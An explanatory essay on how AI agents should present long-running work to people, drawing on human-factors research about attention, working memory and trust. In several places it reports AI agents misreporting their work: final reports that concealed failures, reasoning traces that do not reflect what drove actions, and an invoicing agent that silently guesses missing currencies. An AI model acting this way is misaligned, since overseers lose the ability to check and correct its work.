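# Limited attention and changing trust: how AI agents should present their work to people

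## What it means for an agent to present its work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to do things like run code or send messages. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its invoicing records from an old system to a new one. The agent works for five hours and changes 214 files. Some of the old invoices don't list a currency, and in the first hour the agent assumed, without ever checking, that they were in US dollars. The user who ordered the work now has ten minutes to decide whether to accept it.

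Ten minutes across 214 files is less than three seconds a file, so the user will not read them. The user has to decide based on what the agent presents, which might be a summary with some test results attached. If the summary mentions the blank currencies, the user can ask a colleague in accounts and settle the matter in time. If it leaves them out, the user would have to search five hours of records for a problem they have no reason to suspect. The verification cost of a piece of output is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether it is right. Here it ranges from a minute to most of a day, depending on whether the summary mentions the blank currencies.

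Choices of this kind are hard to find after the fact. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, observe that the evidence for them is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, and that a reasonable choice can still need the user's judgment. One of their examples is dropping incomplete records from a data set, which analysts do all the time but which changes the population the analysis describes. Tests can also miss these choices. To build a benchmark for AI monitors, Sun and colleagues assembled 500 substitutions in working software, each of which changed a documented behavior while the existing tests still passed. The invoicing tests would likewise pass if none of them covered blank currencies.

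### The forms of agent output

An agent's work reaches a person in six main forms, and the person has a different decision to make about each.

| Form | In the invoicing job | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of stages, written before the work starts | Whether this is the right way to do the job |
| Clarifying question | "Some invoices have no currency. Which should I use?" | What the task means, where the instructions ran out |
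| Permission prompt | A request to delete the old export files | Whether to allow this one action |
| Progress update | "90 files converted, two errors repaired" | Whether to step in or leave the agent running |
| Reasoning trace | The running text the model generates as it works | Whether the reasons for a step hold up |
| Final report | A summary of the changes, with totals | Whether to accept the work, check it further or send it back |

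Users like to see an agent's plan. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people delegate long tasks, participants wanted to verify how an AI system intended to proceed, including which tools it would use and how it would recover from errors. They also wrote extensive conditions for when it should check in with them, partly to slow it down. But a plan describes work that hasn't happened yet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The invoicing plan could have been completely sound, because the agent came across the blank currencies only after it had started.

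A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval to take a single action. Approval fatigue is the decline in users' attention to these prompts as they accumulate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes three common arrangements: the user approves each action when prompted, a model reviews actions automatically, or the user sets reusable rules in advance. Commercial products may offer less choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, then examines five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users could not always control the guardrails.

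The wording of confirmation prompts matters as well as their number. A prompt such as "Continue with step 4?" leaves the user to work out what step 4 will do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a vague confirmation returns the work of checking to the user without providing useful evidence. It recommends a prompt that shows the exact effect of the action and the alternatives that remain.

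Even a very good permission prompt would probably not have exposed the currency error, because the agent was allowed to write converted invoices into the new system and the mistake was in what it wrote. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A clarifying question would have helped the invoicing user more than any number of permission prompts, but to ask one, the agent would have had to recognize that it was making an assumption.

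Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that a reasoning trace does not always reflect what drove the agent's actions, even though it is the longest of the six forms and seems to include everything. They cite similar evidence that some final reports have concealed failures. So a user who reads more of an agent's account does not necessarily learn more about its work, and some of the checking has to be done on the files themselves.

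Most design effort so far has gone into the stages of a job before the agent presents its work. *Atlas* (2026) reviews systems in which people and agents write plans together, or in which guards block certain actions until a person approves them. It concludes that these systems mainly help people specify a task beforehand or steer it while it runs. The invoicing user comes in after both stages are over.

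### Human factors and the ironies of automation

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with machines, and designers use its findings to shape the machines. The field developed in aviation and industrial control rooms, where a few people watch over equipment that mostly runs itself and have to act when it does not. In *Ironies of Automation*, the field's classic account of what can go wrong there, Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job and less practice at doing it.

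Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over needs skills that fade without use. A once experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the plant swing around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has to step in suddenly also has no time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing.

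Watching is no easier. Drawing on earlier laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

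The user who comes back to the invoicing job after five hours is in much the same position as the operator who hasn't had the half hour. The user is better off in one respect, because a data migration can often wait, unlike a chemical process. But the user is worse off in another, because a plant operator trains for one plant, whereas an agent's user may face a new kind of task every day. Mitchell and colleagues add that this user is both trying to get the job done and acting as the safeguard against its going wrong.

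Their paper goes further and argues that using agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper that draws on other people's findings. It answers the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs the person to authorize actions within a plan already under way. That seems a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder than evaluating search results, but it doesn't settle whether people can learn to do it well.

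Two of Bainbridge's design rules apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is that if a person must monitor the details of a machine's decisions, the machine has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The second is that automatic systems should fail obviously. If the agent had left the missing currencies blank, the gap would have been visible in the new system and somebody would have asked about it. Instead, the agent filled them in, and those entries looked like all the others.

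### Trust, reliance and reliability

Human factors researchers distinguish trust, reliance and reliability, all of which people loosely call "trust". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research up to that time, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. Reliability is how consistently the system does the job correctly.

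Any two of these can come apart:

- **Trust without reliance.** An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have the time to engage it. The reverse also happens. A user with real doubts about the invoicing work may accept it because the ten minutes have run out, so a record of acceptances is a poor measure of trust.
- **Trust without reliability.** The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene. Lee and See recount that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.
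- **Reliance that changes while reliability does not.** Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The controls were presumably no worse on the nights when the managers stayed at home.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. A person who has little trust in an unreliable system is well calibrated. Making an agent's report more reassuring can therefore raise trust but worsen calibration.

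Trusting automation too much or too little does harm. The usual terms for the results, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

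False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, for example, one agent action in a thousand is harmful, and a detector catches it but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Over a thousand actions, the user sees about 51 warnings, only one of which is real, and most people will have stopped reading them by the fortieth.

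Parasuraman and Riley also call it abuse when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for how it affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A company that gives an employee ten minutes to judge five hours of an agent's work is arguably abusing automation in this sense.

Three narrower terms describe kinds of misuse. Overreliance, as most studies of AI advice use the term, means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as the invoicing user does by approving the migration. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other available evidence. The user would show it by noticing a contract in euros next to an invoice in dollars and going with the invoice. Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. The user would show it by opening no invoices because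 the last ten migrations went well. Automation bias and complacency overlap, and researchers do not always separate them. They call for different remedies, though, because the biased user sees the evidence and discounts it, while the complacent user does not look at it.

### How the two constraints interact

People's limited attention and changing trust limit what an agent can usefully show them. Working memory, the store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking, can take in only a little at a time. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on that store, and a badly organized report uses up capacity the user needs for judging the work. Trust changes with experience, as users revise their view of an agent according to how its work seems to turn out.

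Limited attention and changing trust are harder to handle because they are not independent. People check less as their trust grows, and work they do not check cannot correct that trust. Lee and See describe this pattern in older automation, where operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, how closely practitioners monitored agents varied with their trust and how risky the task felt, and also with time and fatigue, so limited attention and growing trust both reduce checking.

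In the invoicing case, the user accepts the migration and sees no problem at first. Some weeks later a customer in Germany queries a bill, someone in accounts corrects it by hand, and nobody connects the error with the agent. The user considers the migration a success and counts it in the agent's favor when the next job arrives. The user now overestimates the agent's reliability, by an amount that depends on the share of its errors the user learns about.

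Distrust can also sustain itself, because people seldom use a system they do not trust and so see little that might change their minds. Lee and See note that this is worst for automation that carries out actions, which an operator can observe only while relying on it. Agents are automation of this kind, and even a user who relies on one learns little without looking at what it did.

Checking an agent's work less can be reasonable. Lee and See mention a proposal that operators who monitor less may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure, which can be the best use of their time. A user who has seen fifty good jobs could be right to skim the next report. But to judge this, the user needs an estimate of how often the agent fails, and that estimate comes largely from the checks they have given up.

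Mitchell and colleagues worry that the problem could spread beyond the individual user. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If tired users approve work quickly and developers count those approvals as successes, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken checking further. They infer this risk from how such systems learn and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

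Presentation affects both constraints by changing how much effort it takes to check the work. Suppose the final report had opened with the blank currencies, the number of invoices affected and a link to three of them. The user could have spent two of the ten minutes checking those three and found that one of the customers pays in euros. The user would then have caught the error before the company accepted the work, and would have learned before the next migration that this agent fills in missing values by guessing.

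## What is known about limits on attention and working memory

More time would help the user who has ten minutes for the invoicing report, but only up to a point, because people can keep only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once and miss more the longer they watch something. Psychologists have measured these limits since the 1940s, mostly with tasks far simpler than judging an agent's work, so their results are more useful for predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make than how often they will make them.

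### Working memory

The most famous estimate of working memory capacity is seven items, plus or minus two. It comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), although Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several lines of research by coincidence.

Miller's more lasting point is that the limit applies to the number of chunks, the familiar units into which people group what they see or hear, and depends very little on how much information each chunk contains. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, they could repeat only two or three such words. In an experiment that Miller reported, they repeated about five words, and only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each.

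Nelson Cowan's review of later evidence, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the limit at about four chunks. It focused on conditions where people cannot use rehearsal or long-term memory to combine items into larger ones. Researchers still disagree about how the limit works. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, one school holds that people have about four slots and lose whatever does not fit, while another holds that people can store any number of items, but each less precisely as the number grows. On either view, a report is bad if its reader has to weigh ten unfamiliar findings together.

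Expertise makes each chunk larger. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at positions from real games for five seconds each. Of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 back on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. They concluded that the master recognizes familiar groups of pieces and holds a label for each group in working memory. They tested only three players, but their results agreed with earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot.

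A report's word count is therefore a poor measure of how much working memory it takes to follow. "The importer coerced null currency codes to the default" may be a single chunk to a database engineer and five or six to an accountant. But the accountant would see immediately that a customer in Munich should probably not have a dollar invoice. An agent that reports to both of them needs to use plain words for at least the part the accountant has to decide.

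Working memory also fades quickly. Nielsen's guide for interface designers, *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, cites a 1959 experiment in which people tried to remember three letters while unable to rehearse them. Recall fell from about 80 percent after 3 seconds to 10 percent after 18. A user who reads an invoice number on page one of a report and needs it on page six will probably have to go back for it.

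### Where cognitive load comes from

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials work better than others. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish three categories of load:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the task itself. It depends on how many elements a person must consider together, and on what that person already knows. To judge the agent's dollar assumption, the user has to relate the invoice, the customer, the contract and the amount. Better wording will not remove that work.
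- **Extraneous load** comes from the presentation. If the report lists the affected invoice numbers in one file and the customers' countries in another, the user has to remember numbers while searching for countries. A single table would spare them this.
- **Germane load** is the working memory that goes into dealing with the intrinsic load, and so into learning. The user spends some of it on working out that this agent fills in missing values by guessing, which will be useful to know next time.

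Sweller and colleagues originally treated germane load as an extra load that replaced extraneous load. If so, removing clutter should have left total load unchanged, but many experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now describe germane load as a shift of working memory from irrelevant activity to the content of the task. A cleaner layout in an agent's report therefore frees some of the user's working memory, but the user may not use it to check the work.

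The best-supported advice for reports is to reduce extraneous load, the mental effort caused by how information is presented. Nielsen describes a 1992 study in which learners who saw text and diagrams joined together outperformed learners who had to look back and forth between them. A report should likewise put each claim beside its evidence. It is less clear how much explanation to add, because guidance that helps a novice can slow an expert down. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

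### How people allocate attention

According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, psychologists increasingly see attention as the limit on working memory, but they disagree about how to define and measure it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon observed in a 1971 essay that information "consumes the attention of its recipients", so most of the burden of information falls on them (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He concluded that an information system reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

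An agent can write a 3,000-word report in a minute or two, but a user who reads 250 words a minute needs twelve minutes to read it, which is more time than the invoicing user has. A report of that length can still pass Simon's test if it replaces a day of reading files. The test rules out adding a paragraph merely because it was easy to produce.

Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, treated attention as a limited capacity for mental work, which people divide among the things they are doing. How they divide it depends on their current intentions and on fixed tendencies, such as noticing sudden movement or their own name. As the main task gets harder, less capacity remains for monitoring everything else. A user busy with difficult work is therefore more likely to miss an agent's unobtrusive warning at the edge of the screen.

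Kahneman also argued that people have little control over how much effort they put into a given task. In one experiment, he and two colleagues rewarded or fined people either two cents or ten cents a trial and measured the width of their pupils, which increases with mental effort. The larger stake had a marginal effect on an easy task and none on a harder one, whereas the difficulty of the task had a large effect. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive, and the sums were small. But if the result holds more widely, a line such as "Please review carefully" will achieve little. A specific question, such as which currency three particular invoices should be in, gives the user a task that requires attention.

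Two tasks can interfere with each other because they need the same mental processes, so a single pool of capacity cannot explain every case of interference. The psychologist Lee Brooks showed this in *Spatial and Verbal Components of the Act of Recall* (1968). Participants pictured a block letter from memory and classified each of its corners. They took about 28 seconds when they answered by pointing at printed symbols and about 11 when they answered aloud. When they instead classified the words of a remembered sentence, speaking took about 14 seconds and pointing about 10.

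Christopher Wickens, a human factors researcher, developed a theory of separate mental resources to account for results like these. It distinguishes seeing from hearing, spatial from verbal material, and perceiving and thinking from responding. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* proposes a related model of multiple capacities that compares a person doing several tasks to a manufacturer making several products. If Wickens is right, a user writing an email will find an agent's running commentary more disruptive than a short tone or a change of color, although the tone loses this advantage once the user has to think about what it means.

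Wickens and colleagues also modeled where people look. Their SEEV model has four factors: the salience of an area of the display, the effort of looking there, the expectancy of finding something new, and the value of what is there. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

P = aS − bE + cX + dV

Here P is the likelihood of looking at an area, S is salience, E is effort, X is expectancy and V is value, while the small letters are weights. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model is useful for designing access to agents that work in the background and get only a few seconds of attention at a time. It is a position paper and does not test the idea in an experiment.

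Suppose the invoicing agent mentions the blank currencies in gray type on the last page. The note has low salience and takes a lot of effort to reach. Expectancy is low too if the last page of the previous ten reports read "No issues found". The note's value is high, but the user cannot know that before looking. Moving the note to the top makes it more salient and easier to reach. To raise expectancy, the agent would have to leave that space empty whenever it has nothing to report, so that the user can expect any text there to contain something new.

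### Watching, searching and resuming

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching goes back to experiments that Norman Mackworth ran for the British military, which wanted to know why radar operators missed targets. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 percent in each of the next three half hours.

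Unlike Mackworth's signals, which vanished as soon as they appeared, an agent's log stays on the screen. A user who misses a line can return to it, but will do so only if something gives them a reason to. Having a user watch a scrolling log for five hours is therefore a weak safeguard. An automatic check that stops the job when a required field is blank would be much better.

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

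These figures suggest that a user's review adds less protection as agents improve. Suppose a user checks 1,000 items and misses errors at the same rates. If the agent gets 100 items wrong, the user overlooks 16 of them. If a better agent gets only 10 wrong, the user overlooks 3. The better agent is still clearly preferable, but although it makes a tenth as many errors, the number that get past the user falls only about fivefold.

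Some of the misses in such experiments come from answering too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), let people take back their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Later work by Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. An undo period after the user accepts a job is easy to add and may let them correct some slips, but it will not help with an error they never saw.

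Interruptions also make work harder, because a person has to recover their place afterwards. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick had 300 people repeat a series of steps in a fixed order. The computer occasionally interrupted them to make them type a few characters. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of about 4.4 seconds tripled it. A permission prompt that takes three seconds to dismiss can therefore cause a mistake in whatever else the user was doing.

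The evidence on slower tasks is more mixed. Nielsen cites a 2008 study in which interrupted office workers finished sooner than those who weren't interrupted, apparently by working faster, but reported more stress and effort. The popular claim that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to refocus does not appear in that paper.

Long agent runs make it harder for users to pick a task back up. A user may give instructions at nine in the morning and judge the result at two in the afternoon, after hours of other work. Nielsen recommends that when the agent delivers its result, it restate what the user asked for, what it did and what changed. The user would then not have to reconstruct the original request before checking the result.

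### Situation awareness

A person can see every fact on a display and still not know what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and air traffic controllers, gave the standard account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She defined it as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The invoicing user perceives that some records had no currency, comprehends that the agent has billed euro customers in dollars, and projects that next month's bills will also be wrong. A typical activity log helps with perception, but the reader has to work out what the entries mean and what will happen next.

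People who only monitor an automated system tend to understand less of what is happening. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a narrow field, at five levels of control from fully manual to fully automatic. When the expert system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working manually. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss of understanding mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and found that its size depended on how much control people kept.

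A fuller log would not have helped those participants much, since they already had the facts. The experiment supports giving people some part in the decisions. A user who chooses the currency for the blank invoices is likely to understand the migration better than one who reads that the agent chose it, although being asked interrupts them.

### Problems with the measurements

The kinds of cognitive load are hard to tell apart, even in principle. In *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, de Jong (2009) points out that the theory comes close to defining good (germane) load as whatever helps learning and bad (extraneous) load as whatever hinders it. The same material can count as germane for a novice and extraneous for an expert. In many of the studies de Jong reviewed, researchers didn't measure load, but inferred that it must have been too high in one group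 because that group had learned less.

Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, tried to measure the three kinds of load separately. In one method, they taught people the differences before asking them to rate 24 learning situations. If people need a lesson before they can report their extraneous load, a product team is unlikely to learn much about it from a pop-up survey.

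Scores from questionnaires about overall load have no agreed meaning. De Jong found scales with 5, 7, 9, 10 and 100 points, some of which asked about effort and others about difficulty. The best-performing group in one study rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while the worst-performing group in another rated its load at 2.5.

Human factors researchers more often use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People give subjective ratings of a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and of their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare these six factors in pairs to show which contributed most to the workload. *Comparison of the effect of 360° versus two-dimensional virtual reality video*, a trial in medical education, cites correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between another load questionnaire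 and standard measures that include the NASA-TLX, which means the questionnaire shares only 16 to 38 percent of its variation with each of them. A more basic problem with using such scores to judge an agent's report is that a user who approves the migration without reading anything will truthfully report a low workload.

Situation awareness has a similar weakness. John Flach warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995) that it can become a circular explanation, in which an operator's failure to respond is explained by lost awareness but is also the evidence for it. Endsley usually addresses this by freezing a simulation and questioning people about it, which measures their awareness separately from their performance. After users approve a job, a company could similarly ask them what the agent changed.

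The idea that willpower runs out with use has held up worst when retested. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students free to eat the chocolates. In 2016 a group of 23 laboratories tested the general effect with a different task and more than 2,100 participants, and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. A second project, with 36 laboratories, found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations in 2021.

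Users may stop reading approval prompts because they have learned that almost all of them are harmless, rather than because each decision uses up some willpower, as people often explain approval fatigue. Rest would help if the cause were depleted willpower, but it would not change what users have learned. Sending fewer prompts, and making sure that a larger share of them matter, would help in either case.

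The design conclusions that hold up are based on people's behavior rather than their reports of mental workload. Whichever theory of attention is correct, people make more errors after brief interruptions and miss rare targets. So an agent should not depend on someone watching it continuously, and it should help users find their place when they return.

The case for placing a claim next to its evidence also holds, with some limits. De Jong notes that putting everything in one place can make it unreadable and cites a finding that redundant text can help if it is short and close to what it refers to. Most of this evidence comes from students learning new material, so applying it to people judging finished work is an inference.

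Cowan's limit of four chunks applies to what a person has to hold in mind at the same moment, so it does not justify a rule that reports should have four bullet points. A user can get through forty items if they can settle each one separately, but a single decision that depends on six unfamiliar facts scattered over three pages is much harder.

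## How trust in a machine forms, falls and recovers

How closely a user reads an agent's report depends partly on how much they trusted the agent beforehand. Researchers have explained in detail how such trust forms and changes, but most of them had in mind industrial controllers, drones or navigation aids, whose reliability tends to stay the same and whose failures tend to be visible. An agent's reliability tends to vary more, and its failures tend to be harder to see.

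### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A user's trust in the invoicing agent might rest on ten clean migrations (performance), on knowing that it compares record counts after every batch (process), or on knowing that its developer designed it for accounting data (purpose).

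People also infer one ground for trust from another. A user who knows only that the developer designed the agent for accounting may assume that it handles currencies sensibly, and so expect correct invoices. Lee and See argue that trust is fairly robust when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. If a user trusts the agent only because ten migrations went cleanly, a fault in the eleventh can destroy that trust. A user who also understands how the agent converts records may see that the fault affects only blank fields, and keep trusting the rest.

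Trust does not seem to grow through fixed stages that would let designers show people the right information at each one. Between people, it often seems to start with predictability and end in faith, but Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found the reverse order, with faith first, among operators of a simulated plant. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of it working. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their own earlier attempt to reproduce Muir and Moray's order failed. The safer claim is that people build trust from whatever information they have. A new user of an agent has the developer's description and the opinions of colleagues, but no record of the agent's performance.

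Trust is also partly a feeling. Lee and See hold that people reach it by analyzing evidence, by placing the machine in a familiar category, and by reacting emotionally, and that the emotional reaction influences the analysis more than the reverse. Cues that have little to do with reliability can therefore affect trust. In a survey they cite of over 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on factors such as a quick response and a listed street address. In another study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. An agent can write an equally tidy summary of a correct migration and a faulty one, so a reassuring layout doesn't show the user whether the invoices were migrated correctly.

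### How well trust fits the machine

A person's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be a poor guide to what needs checking, so Lee and See add two measures, resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. Suppose a company runs three agents that succeed on 60, 80 and 98 percent of their tasks, and a user expects each to succeed about 80 percent of the time. The user's trust is almost exactly right on average, but they will check the best agent more than necessary and the worst one far too little.

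Trust is specific when it distinguishes between parts of a system (functional specificity) and follows changes in the system over time (temporal specificity). If the invoicing agent is excellent at converting dates but poor at filling gaps, a user with high functional specificity would check only the filled gaps. If an update made the agent worse on Tuesday, a user with high temporal specificity would trust it less on Wednesday. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable. The user keeps relying on the agent after it has got worse, and may then abandon it after somebody has fixed it.

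People can trust each part of a system separately when they can see the parts. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An agent's user has less information for judging each task separately, because the results of date conversion and gap filling appear in the same report, written in the same tone.

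Lee and See also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose capabilities people can judge. The best-performing methods are sometimes very hard to understand, so Lee and See, like Bainbridge, accept that it may be worth losing some performance to have a system people can follow.

### What people bring to a new machine

Two people can see the same machine do the same work and trust it differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also called *Trust in Automation*, divide this variation into three layers, based on 127 experiments from 101 papers:

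- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task and how busy the person is. A user may trust the invoicing agent on a test copy of the records but not on the live ones.
- **Learned trust** comes from what a person knows about the particular system, first by reputation and then from using it.

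*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people's general beliefs about machines shape their first impressions of a system and matter less as they learn about it. One such belief is the perfect automation schema, which combines high expectations with all-or-none thinking, the view that people should abandon a system if it makes an error. A user with this belief may at first trust an agent more than most people do, but give up on it sooner.

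The same paper distinguishes the cues a system gives from how a person interprets them. If a report states that 98 percent of tests passed, one user may think the work is nearly perfect, while another may want to know about the other 2 percent. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, similarly treat helping people assess a system accurately as a goal in itself, as well as making the system trustworthy. Developers can greatly improve an agent without making it easier for anyone to judge.

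### Trust and self-confidence

Whether someone relies on a machine also depends on what they think of the alternative, which is often doing the job themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators who could run a simulated pasteurization plant by hand or switch on automatic controllers. Their results suggest that people tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability to do the job, and to take manual control otherwise.

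The rule fits the results from the plant well. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) combined operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence with their individual biases toward manual or automatic control. The resulting model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in how they used three controllers. Driving research also offers some support. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

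The rule describes what people do, which may not be what they should do, because self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

The rule needs some adjustment for agents. An accountant who cannot write a migration script has almost no confidence in doing the job by hand, so the rule predicts that they will use the agent even if they trust it very little. That may be sensible, since the migration would not get done otherwise. But the plant operators chose between manual and automatic control, whereas the accountant can also check some of the agent's work before accepting it. The relevant self-confidence is then their confidence in checking the work, which may be high for the parts that involve currencies.

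Reliance can also rise without any rise in trust. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that using agents erodes people's skills, users will gradually lose confidence in their own work and hand over more of it to an agent that has not improved.

### A model of learned trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe learned trust mathematically. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust) whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The model's prediction is the average of the curve:

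trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount, the failure weight, to b. The weights and the starting values of a and b differ from person to person. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the starting values stand for the trust a person brings, and the weights determine how the person learns from experience.

Suppose a new user starts with a = 1 and b = 1, and has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show the typical pattern:

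| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After nine successes | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| After 30 further successes | 40 | 4 | 0.91 |

One failure lowers trust far more than one success raises it, and the agent needs 30 more successes to restore this user's trust to its earlier level. Another failure at that point would reduce trust only to 0.85, because the user has more experience with the agent by then, but recovery would still take 30 successes. To keep this user's trust at 0.91, the agent has to get about 30 tasks right for each one it gets wrong, a success rate of nearly 97 percent.

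The larger failure weight explains only part of the drop. Trust that is already high can fall much further than it can rise. If the user also gave failures a weight of 1, a tenth success would raise trust from 0.91 to 0.92, while a failure would lower it to 0.83. So a sharp loss of trust after an error does not necessarily mean the user is overreacting.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment. Thirty-nine people steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with the help of an automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the best-fitting failure weight was larger than the success weight.

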